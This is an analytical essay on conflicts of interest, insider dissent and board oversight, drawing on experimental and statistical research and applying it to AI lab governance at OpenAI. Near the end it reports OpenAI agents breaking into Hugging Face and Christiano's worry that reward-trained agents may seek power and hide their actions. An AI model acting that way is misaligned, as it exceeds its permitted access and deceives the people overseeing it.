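Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had advisers recommend one of two lotteries. One was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers earned a reward only if the listener took the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery without mentioning their reward, 52% of listeners followed the advice. When the advisers disclosed it, 81% did, although they reported trusting the advice less. These listeners felt awkward about depriving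 the adviser of the money. In a further experiment, 84% followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the interest personally, compared with 52% when someone else disclosed it. Directors and regulators who meet a lab's scientists in person might feel the same awkwardness, though newspaper readers don't.

### When disclosure works better

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias in advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three examples. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

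Cain and Banker object that all three designs made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it, which feedback then exposed as lies. In the coin-jar experiment the range was wide, so an adviser who suggested $25 might have meant it. Cain is defending an earlier finding and so has a stake in the argument, but anyone can check the point against the designs.

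Both kinds of case occur at AI labs. An insider who lies about whether a lab ran a particular test risks exposure, because that is a matter of fact. But if an insider judges that the result makes a model safe enough to release, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a wrong judgement reflects bias or an honest mistake. Disclosure should work better for factual claims.

*Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers did not expect listeners to react much to a disclosure, and did not consider deception more acceptable after making one. These findings count against both of the explanations Cain and his co-authors proposed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but let advisers build reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and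 that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Insiders at AI labs face little competition of this kind, since few other people have seen the evidence.

Patients can also learn about a doctor's conflict of interest and carry on as before. In a field experiment with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, researchers sent some of them a letter before their appointments about their doctors' financial ties to industry. Afterwards, 57% of those sent the letter knew about the ties, but the group's trust in their doctors did not measurably fall. Changing doctors when ill is difficult, and someone who needs to know about an unreleased model may have as little choice about whom to ask.

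### How readers judge people with a stake

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked readers directly how much a conflict of interest would reduce their trust, whereas the coin-jar experiments had people act on biased advice. They surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists. Each person read and rated short descriptions of research findings, then learned of a randomly assigned conflict and reported how their trust had changed. The researchers converted the verbal answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" as 20% and "seriously" as 50%, so the figures are better for comparing conflicts than as exact amounts.

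| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| Author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| Author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| Data provider could review the paper before publication | −52% |
| Data provider had waived the right to review it | +12% |

Raising the fee a hundredfold lowered trust in the author by only seven more points. A company's right to review the paper lowered trust more than anything else in the survey, including a $1 million payment. If people read AI evaluations in the same way, a lab gains more credibility by giving up editorial control than by refusing to pay the evaluator. But waiving review raised trust almost entirely among economists. The general public's trust rose by a statistically insignificant 3%, perhaps because people outside research don't know how common such rights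 are.

Barrios and colleagues also show why the drop in trust understates the damage. Readers who already suspect a conflict will have marked the work down before anyone discloses it. If r is the fall in trust on disclosure and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the full discount is

r ÷ [1 − λ(1 − r)].

Trust fell by 28% on average on disclosure, and 39% of the papers in a leading economics journal had potential conflicts. If readers already expected conflicts at that rate, they value a conflicted paper at about 61% of an otherwise identical one without the conflict, a discount of 39%. At AI labs, readers may expect nearly every insider to have a stake. If they expect it of 90%, a fall of only 5% on disclosure would correspond to a discount of about 34%. Readers may therefore distrust insiders heavily even if disclosure barely lowers their trust.

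The survey also tested findings that went against the interest in question. When a study of a ride-sharing company used the industry's own data, trust fell by 27% if the results favoured the industry and by 13% if they did not. When a Republican donor found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, trust fell by 32%, but when such a donor found a benefit, the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Economists trusted an author 4% more if the result contradicted the author's earlier book, while the general public trusted the author 19% less whichever way the result went.

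Speaking against one's interest thus mostly reduced the credibility lost by having an interest, and seldom added any. In theory, criticism from a pressured insider can be stronger evidence than the same criticism from an outsider who faces no such pressure. These readers gave inconvenient findings less extra weight than the theory would justify, which suggests that an embarrassing admission by a lab employee may persuade people less than it should.

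Experts were also more lenient towards conflicts of interest in their own field. When a paper on trading strategies disclosed that its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists cut their trust by 15%, and economists who study industries and competition cut theirs by 36%. For a supermarket merger study by a paid expert witness, financial economists cut their trust by 39% and the competition economists by 23%. AI researchers may likewise be too forgiving of colleagues at the labs, although they are also best able to follow the technical argument.

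The coin-jar estimators discounted the advice too little, while these readers reported large discounts. Both results can be right. The survey was openly about conflicts of interest, and nobody lost money by answering badly, whereas the estimators had to choose a number with little information besides the advice.

### Criticism from members and from outsiders

An insider critic has two audiences, colleagues at the lab and everyone else. Most research on group membership concerns the first. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments in which people took criticism of their group less defensively from a fellow member than from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

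*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether people accept criticism more readily from members of their group because members know more about it. Australians read criticism of Australia, and they were as defensive toward foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years as toward those who had never visited, according to the University of Queensland (2004). Their reaction depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. In a third experiment, members lost their advantage when they did not seem committed to the group.

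This means that an outside assessor may spend months studying a lab's models without making its staff much less defensive. It also means that colleagues are most likely to listen to an employee while they still believe the employee wants the lab to succeed. A researcher about to leave for a competitor may get a much colder reception for the same argument.

Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found in *Keeping it in-house* that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders than within the group. In another experiment, the member's advantage disappeared when the criticism was clearly going to reach a large public audience. Insider critics speak in public, so they may have little of this advantage among their colleagues.

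The wider public might still prefer insider critics. *Rules of engagement* reports three experiments on statements about Europe's refugee crisis, in which people favoured criticism from within a group over criticism from outside, even when the group was not their own. They thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert, whereas experience had made no difference to the Australians. Perhaps bystanders, who have no national pride to defend, pay more attention to who is likely to know the facts.

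The size of these effects is uncertain. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judge that most of the classic studies had too few participants to be reliable, though they too describe bystanders as disapproving of criticism between groups. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports a successful replication among African American, European American and Latin American students. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois found in *United we stand* (2010) that the effect also varies with conflict between the groups. All of this research concerns nations, religions and ethnic groups, whose members are not paid to belong. An audience that knows about an employee's shares may be less ready to assume constructive motives.

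### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A board with no dissenters can appoint one by asking a member to argue against a release. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a person who really disagrees. The magazine Spirituality & Health (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others also preferred a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue the opposing case. All the arguments came from a script, and the dissenter's were identical in both versions.

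When the participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to produce more arguments for the view they already held. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), counted and graded the solutions that people proposed. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned case, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People who faced the sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any of the three.

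The words were the same, so the benefit must have come from the listeners' belief that the speaker meant them. Staff assigned to attack a lab's safety case will still find errors, because the flaws in a test don't depend on who points them out. But the exercise may make the lab's leaders more confident, because they have heard the objections and rehearsed the answers. If so, a board gains something from including a director who is known to disagree, even if an assigned critic could have made all the same points.

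### Careers and large shareholdings

None of the experiments described here tested real insider critics. The closest incentive to a career incentive was the $10 of future business in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's study. Only 17% of the agents who hoped for this business endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. Two-thirds of the revisions pushed the valuation further in the client's favour, so the lower endorsement rate doesn't show independence.

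An experimental session lasts about an hour, while AI lab employees may hold shares worth millions of dollars for years, among friends who hold them too. These larger stakes could make the bias stronger than it was in the experiments, but they also bring lawyers, professional reputations and the threat of prosecution. Moore and his co-authors consider the absence of any punishment for fraud perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to working professionals. They suspect that punishment would not cancel the bias, since the pressure to please a client is immediate and a penalty is distant and unlikely, but their experiments didn't test this.

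Participants worked alone, which may also have made them better behaved than a team would be. Cain's review of earlier research found that groups tend to cooperate less with outsiders than individuals do, and to make stingier offers in bargaining games. A lab's safety claims usually come from a team that has discussed them at length.

Random assignment is the great strength of these experiments, but it also removes the effects of selection. The experimenters decided who would be an adviser and who would have a conflict of interest, whereas people choose to join AI labs and labs choose whom to hire. Researchers also can't randomly assign scientists a board seat and $5 million in shares and then follow them for ten years, so evidence about stakes of that size has to come from the records of real directors and reviewers.

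## Statistical studies of directors and expert reviewers with ties

The ties in records of votes, pay and resignations were not assigned at random. Chief executives help choose directors, and drug companies may hire scientists who already think well of their drugs. The strength of each study's evidence therefore depends on whom the researchers compared.

### How often directors dissent

Companies in the United States don't publish how individual directors vote. China's securities regulator has required companies to do so since 2004, including naming the directors who objected and giving their opinions. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case up to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals and estimate that dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9%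 of independent directors dissented even once in those nine years, and most dissenters acted alone. China's consensus-driven culture may partly explain why dissent was so rare, but it was also rare in Israel, where directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain who dissented. On these split votes, the average director had a 34% chance of dissenting. Directors ten years older were about 3 percentage points less likely to dissent. Chinese directors may serve only two terms, and those in their first, who still needed management's support for a second, were about 5 points less likely to dissent. Well-known directors and lawyers dissented more. Heads of other companies dissented least, and directors who shared a home province, university,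 employer or military unit with the company's leaders also tended not to dissent.

This design covers only boards that split, which are a tiny and unusual minority. When the researchers added similar companies without any dissent, first-term directors no longer appeared less likely to object. They attribute this to managers bringing fewer dubious proposals to boards whose directors are willing to object. A board may therefore record few objections either because its directors are timid or because managers expect them to object. The two formal requests for delay by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are similarly hard to interpret, since staff may fix some problems in anticipation of the committee's objections.

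Directors who dissented won reappointment less often than their colleagues (45% against 56%) and left before their term ended more often (10.7% against 7.1%). But over the next three years they gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than those colleagues, though only the less prominent directors benefited. These comparisons don't prove that the dissenting vote caused these outcomes, because a director who has fallen out with management may both dissent and leave for that reason.

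Other research on China casts doubt on this reward. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) studied independent directors' formal opinions instead of their votes, and concluded in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* that directors who objected tended to lose directorships and got no long-run benefit. Both results could be right for different groups of companies. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which whether directors benefit more from a tough or a friendly reputation depends on how well companies in general are governed. There are only a few frontier labs, so a director or researcher whom one lab regards as difficult has few comparable places to go.

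About 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway, but the objections still had consequences. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, press coverage multiplied, banks lent less, and the regulator almost always investigated. People outside the boardroom had to learn of the vote to react this way, which they couldn't do if an AI lab director's vote against a release were recorded only in the minutes.

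The threat of punishment also seems to encourage dissent. When regulators punished a company, directors who had dissented were less likely to receive a penalty themselves than those who had not (about 31% compared with 44%), although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese boards, found that directors voted against management more often after someone in their network received a penalty for negligence.

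### Friends and appointees of the chief executive

Stock exchanges and regulators mostly define a director's independence by financial and family ties. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) also considered social ties. They searched the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 for directors who shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did once the researchers stopped counting socially tied directors as independent. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were formally independent, but five of those ten had social ties to the chief executive. One of the five came from the same town and university as the chief executive and had given the chief executive's son a job.

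Formal independence alone made no significant difference to chief executives' pay. Where most directors were also socially independent, pay was $3.3 million lower on average. The overall average was $12.8 million. Chief executives with social ties to their boards were also less likely to lose their jobs or have their pay cut over poor results.

One objection is that a complicated company may need both an expensive chief executive and a board that works well with them. Hwang and Kim reply that the extra pay was followed by worse performance, which is hard to explain if the money bought better management. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a powerful chief executive may obtain both friendly directors and high pay, in which case the friendships are partly a result of that power.

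In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) used a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They call these directors "co-opted". Their data cover about 1,500 large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% of all directors were co-opted. They compared each company with itself over time, allowing for its size, its performance and the chief executive's years in office.

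The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation rise (32 percentage points) in the co-opted share, and whether each result held up in a further test.

| Outcome | Change with more co-opted directors | Result of the further test |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency of poor share returns to cost the chief executive the job | About two-thirds weaker | Same direction, borderline evidence |
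| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, about $345,000 a year | Same direction, strong evidence |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, not significant | Not significant |
| Capital investment | 3% higher | Same direction, not significant |

The further test used a 2002 reform, in which the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq moved to require independent majorities on boards. Companies that fell short added new independent directors, and because these directors joined under the existing chief executive, the rule also increased co-option. The researchers could therefore study an increase that the companies did not choose. They still have to assume that the other reforms of 2002 affected pay and dismissals equally in companies that already complied and those that didn't. Their measure of dismissal is also crude, since it counts any chief executive who left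 before age 60.

Directors appointed after the chief executive took office ("co-opted" directors) did not monitor the chief executive noticeably better when they were formally independent. Stricter oversight was associated with independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office. If a lab responds to criticism by adding several independent directors under the same chief executive, this research gives little reason to expect them to make oversight much stricter.

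The measure fits AI labs imperfectly, though. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every outside director there counts as co-opted, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. Coles and colleagues had in mind boards whose members the chief executive helps select. Where a separate body elects directors, it is better to ask how much influence the chief executive has over that body.

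Later research is mixed, according to *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, argue that co-opted boards also protect managers from hostile buyers. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, since managers who are less afraid of dismissal can take risks. Investors may welcome that, but at a lab the same protection could make it easier to take risks with safety. Adams and Ferreira's friendly-boards model predicts that chief executives tell friendly directors more, but these studies do not measure that benefit.

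Gifts can create ties that formal definitions of independence don't cover. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay at companies that gave to charities connected with members of the board's pay committee. A lab could create a similar tie by giving a research grant or free computing to a director's university group, even if the director personally received nothing.

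### What a resignation reveals

Directors who lose an argument can leave and say why. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared 52 announcements of resignations by outside directors between 1990 and 2003 with 52 departures of outside directors that had no press announcement. In half of the announcements, the directors said they were too busy or had personal reasons. The other half mostly involved conflict with management or trouble at the company, but the researchers also included directors who gave no reason in this group.

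Share prices fell by 3.1% over three days after the conflict resignations and did not change significantly after the others. The directors who resigned in conflict were typically finance professionals in their mid-fifties who sat on the audit or pay committee. Their companies had weaker boards, falling profits and signs of manipulated accounts. Those who left quietly were about ten years older and seemed to be retiring. Dewally and Peck conclude that directors speak out to protect their own reputations.

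In the six months after a conflict resignation, the companies' shares outperformed the market and their top managers changed more often. Dewally and Peck think public criticism pushed the remaining directors to act. I would treat this as only suggestive, because there were just 26 such announcements. Share prices may simply have recovered from a bad period, and the researchers acknowledge that some directors may have left because they knew changes were coming. Seven companies in the conflict group also left the stock exchange, two of them after filing for bankruptcy. The researchers assumed that these companies' shares matched the market in the missing months, which may overstate the average return.

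An unexplained departure can also be a warning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, found that companies performed worse after outside directors left unexpectedly, and were more likely to correct their accounts and face fraud lawsuits. Gocek (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, summarises a causal test indicating that directors leave because they foresee trouble, rather than causing it by leaving. Such departures give outsiders useful information, but the company loses an overseer when it needs one.

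Since 2004, American securities rules have required companies to disclose within four days whether a director resigned over a disagreement with management. The rule doesn't cover directors who disagree but stay. It will apply to Anthropic once its shares trade publicly.

### Scientists with ties to drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Like a lab's advisory scientists, these experts judge technical evidence but don't make the final decision. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared how members with and without financial ties voted, using 15 years of votes by 1,379 members.

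Members without ties had roughly a 52% chance of voting in favour of the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The chance was about 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor, and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any competitor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias.

Competing interests might cancel out, or an expert with many clients might not depend much on any of them. Companies might also all want to hire the most eminent scientists, who have the strongest reputations to protect. The votes are consistent with all three explanations. The main reason to doubt that ties cause favorable votes is that companies choose their advisers. A scientist who believes in a drug is more likely to work with its maker, and might have voted for it without any payment. The FDA also screens members for conflicts,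 so its committees probably exclude people with the largest stakes.

The results depend heavily on how a conflict is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did. Even broader definitions can miss indirect ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

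A company that pays for a study usually has more influence than one that pays a committee member, because it can help design the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers on this subject. Drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

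Companies may choose to fund studies of products they already expect to work, which would explain some of the gap. But differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the gap. A well-run trial can still favour the sponsor if it compares the new drug with a weak alternative, and a company can leave disappointing trials unpublished. When labs test their own models, they similarly decide which dangers to test for, how hard to try to defeat the safeguards and which results to publish. An outside reviewer who only checks that the lab ran its tests properly would miss a bias in these choices.

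### When expertise outweighs bias

Excluding everyone with a tie can exclude the people who know most. Danielle Li (2017) measured this trade-off in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of nearly 100,000 grant applications scored by committees of scientists for the US National Institutes of Health. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

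Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would not separate quality from favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on a committee but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar qualifications. Each additional close reviewer who was a permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 2.2%.

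To separate bias from better judgement, Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Many rejected applicants did the research anyway, so she matched applications to later publications and counted the citations. Close reviewers favoured work in their own area whatever its quality, but they were also better at telling which projects in that area were good. She estimated that ignoring their closeness would reduce the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%, which suggests that expertise slightly outweighed bias in this setting. The estimate uses citations to measure quality, so if researchers across a field share the reviewers' tastes, those tastes will look like good judgement.

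A little arithmetic helps to show when the balance would change. Suppose reviewers score a model's safety out of 100. The insiders all lean the same way by b points, and their individual errors have a typical size of e. Outsiders have no such leaning, but they make larger individual errors, of size o. They also share an error of typical size g, because the lab has withheld the same evidence from all of them. If each panel has n members and averages their scores, the insiders have the lower average squared error as long as

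b² < g² + (o² − e²) ÷ n.

In an invented example, an insider's individual error (e) is 6 points, an outsider's (o) is 10, and no evidence is withheld. A single insider then does better than a single outsider if the insider's bias is below 8 points. For panels of nine, the limit falls to about 2.7 points, because averaging removes much of the outsiders' individual error but none of the insiders' shared bias. If withheld evidence also gives the outsiders a shared error of 8 points, the limit for panels of nine rises to about 8.4.

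The close reviewers in Li's study each favoured their own area of research, so their biases did not all help the same applicants. But employees of one lab nearly all gain when that lab does well. Adding more of them to a safety review reduces careless mistakes but not their shared bias, so a unanimous verdict from 20 employees may not be much more reliable than a verdict from five.

### Equity and scarce experts at AI labs

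The ties in these studies can't be ranked on a common scale, because one researcher counted votes and another measured pay. Within the drug committees, the most worrying tie was an advisory role for the sponsor alone. A scientist who advises only one AI lab has the same kind of tie. One who advises several competing labs may be less biased about any single model, but could still favour the whole industry on a question such as regulation. Pham-Kanter's comparison doesn't test for that industry-wide bias, since the committees voted on particular drugs.

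The effect of equity is harder to assess, because the independent directors in the Chinese data received an average of about $6,840 a year, far less than many lab employees' shares are worth. A large shareholding doesn't always keep a critic quiet. Dewally and Peck found that directors who resigned in conflict owned more stock than other directors. Their shares gave them a reason to care about falling profits and doubtful accounts, which hurt shareholders. But if a safety failure would mainly harm the public, or a delay would help a competitor, owning shares gives an insider a reason to play down the risk.

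Most research on boards, including Adams and Ferreira's model, measures directors by how well they serve shareholders. A board could pass these tests by dismissing a chief executive who loses money, and still approve a dangerous AI model that is likely to be profitable. Researchers can compare grant reviewers' scores with later citations, but they have no similar record for safety verdicts. If a lab releases an AI model and nothing goes wrong, the verdict that it was safe may have been correct, or the lab may have been lucky.

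Few outsiders have worked on training or testing the largest models, which strengthens the case for using people with ties. But the labs cause part of this scarcity by deciding who gets access. Li's outside reviewers knew less about a field because they had specialised in something else, and no committee could quickly change that. A capable outside AI researcher, by contrast, may know less about a lab's model only because the lab hasn't shared its test records. Sharing them would reduce g in the formula, and so reduce how much insider bias is worth accepting.

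## Directors of AI labs who have spoken in public

Jiang and colleagues could study dissent among Chinese directors because companies had to publish it. American AI labs don't have to, so the evidence about their directors comes from the few who have spoken publicly, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Helen Toner, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter have sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. They took different risks and told the public very different amounts.

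### Helen Toner and *Decoding Intentions*

Toner joined the board in 2021. Her main job was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. In October 2023, the center published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper applies the idea of costly signals to governments' and companies' promises about AI.

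"Decoding Intentions" used as one example the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The paper argued that researchers had liked the document, but that it did little to signal a wider commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had pushed competitors to hurry out their own products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. "Decoding Intentions" treated this delay as a credible signal, since Anthropic gave up early revenue and attention, and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

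This criticism was mild and rested entirely on public facts. Readers could check the release dates without trusting Toner. But the paper left out something relevant that she knew. According to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, she said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Her readers in 2023 would have assumed that she had known more about the most important product launch in the company's history.

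Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. He then told colleagues by email that it was dangerous for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company. He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as academic work.

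Altman was probably right that a director's criticism carries weight. People assume that a director has seen things they haven't, so they may read a comment on public facts as a hint about private ones. But this is a reason for directors to say clearly what their criticism is based on, rather than stay silent. If a company treats any public criticism by its directors as an offence, outsiders have no reason to believe those directors when they praise it.

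Senior people at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, then discussed removing Toner from the board. Toner later said that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. A person familiar with Altman's view told Charles Duhigg, for a December 2023 New Yorker article, that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but denied manipulating the board.

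### How much the paper explains Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, about a month after the paper came out, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details.

Toner says the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he tried to remove her in late October, although the timing suggests to many people that the quarrel over the paper caused his dismissal. She has an obvious reason to give this account, because a vote to save her own seat would look petty. But Sutskever's conduct supports her. He had taken part in the talks about removing her and then voted to dismiss Altman, which would be strange if the vote had been meant to protect her.

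The directors also had a longer list of complaints. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz discusses an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who describe a tense call after the firing in which the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call said he replied that he couldn't change his personality. Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it. The paper probably mattered mainly because Altman's reaction to it led the directors to compare what he had told each of them, which gave them a fresh example of the behaviour they already distrusted.

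Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. During the standoff, executives argued that the directors would breach their duties if they let the company collapse, and Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Her reading of the nonprofit's legal duties was defensible, but it persuaded few employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price.

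The OpenAI directors had more formal power than any other insider critic could have, and they used all of it when they fired Sam Altman. But they gave staff and investors no evidence for their judgment of him. People who liked and trusted Altman couldn't check that judgment, so they had little reason to change their minds.

### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley explained themselves six months later, in an essay for The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They also wrote that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety rules. They had once hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself, but had concluded that no such structure could reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments would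 have to regulate the industry.

In the podcast interview the same week, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey reported an example in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

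That example is stronger evidence than the rest of the account because it can be checked against paperwork that OpenAI should still have. "Toxic" is a judgement on which two honest people who sat through the same meetings could disagree. The example also bears on Adams and Ferreira's model, in which chief executives control what directors learn. Toner caught the error by asking for a document, and a director who had only listened to the presentation would have voted on false information.

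Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had also joined the board, rejected the former directors' claims in The Economist a few days later. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months.

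Much of this reply is consistent with Toner's claims. The old board may have fired Altman for a lack of candour, as the directors said at the time, and safety processes may have been among the things he was not candid about. Managers might not have thought the launch of ChatGPT worth a board discussion because its underlying model was not new, but that does not contradict Toner's claim that they hadn't told the board. Altman's openness with new directors, in the months after he nearly lost his job, is also weak evidence about how he treated their predecessors.

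Both pairs had something to defend. Toner and McCauley had made a decision that failed badly, while Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The documents could settle much of the dispute, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Outsiders therefore still have to choose which pair of insiders to believe about whether OpenAI's directors received false information about safety in 2022.

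OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the same week as the exchange. The former directors should not get much credit for this, because several well-known safety researchers had just left the company and their departures had drawn at least as much attention.

### Paul Christiano's statement on joining

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

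On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He argued that AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research and improve their successors so quickly that six months could bring more progress in algorithms than roughly the previous nine years. Labs also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done, and he thought the recent incidents showed that this worry was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said that these were subjective beliefs rather than results from a precise model.

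He also told readers that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Few directors ask the public not to draw conclusions from their presence. The advice is sound because readers who follow it don't have to rely on his opinion of OpenAI.

OpenAI could still benefit from the inference Christiano disclaimed. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. His own statement also included mild praise that outsiders can't check. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues.

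Christiano says that he holds no OpenAI shares. After his appointment, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which contained a non-disparagement clause, when he left in 2021. He had not previously discussed this in public. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, disclosed in 2024 that he had signed such an agreement only to avoid losing his vested shares, and that it also forbade him to reveal the agreement (Fortune, 2024). Earlier that month, after another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents. While the agreement bound Christiano, the public could learn nothing from his silence about OpenAI's faults, and did not know this.

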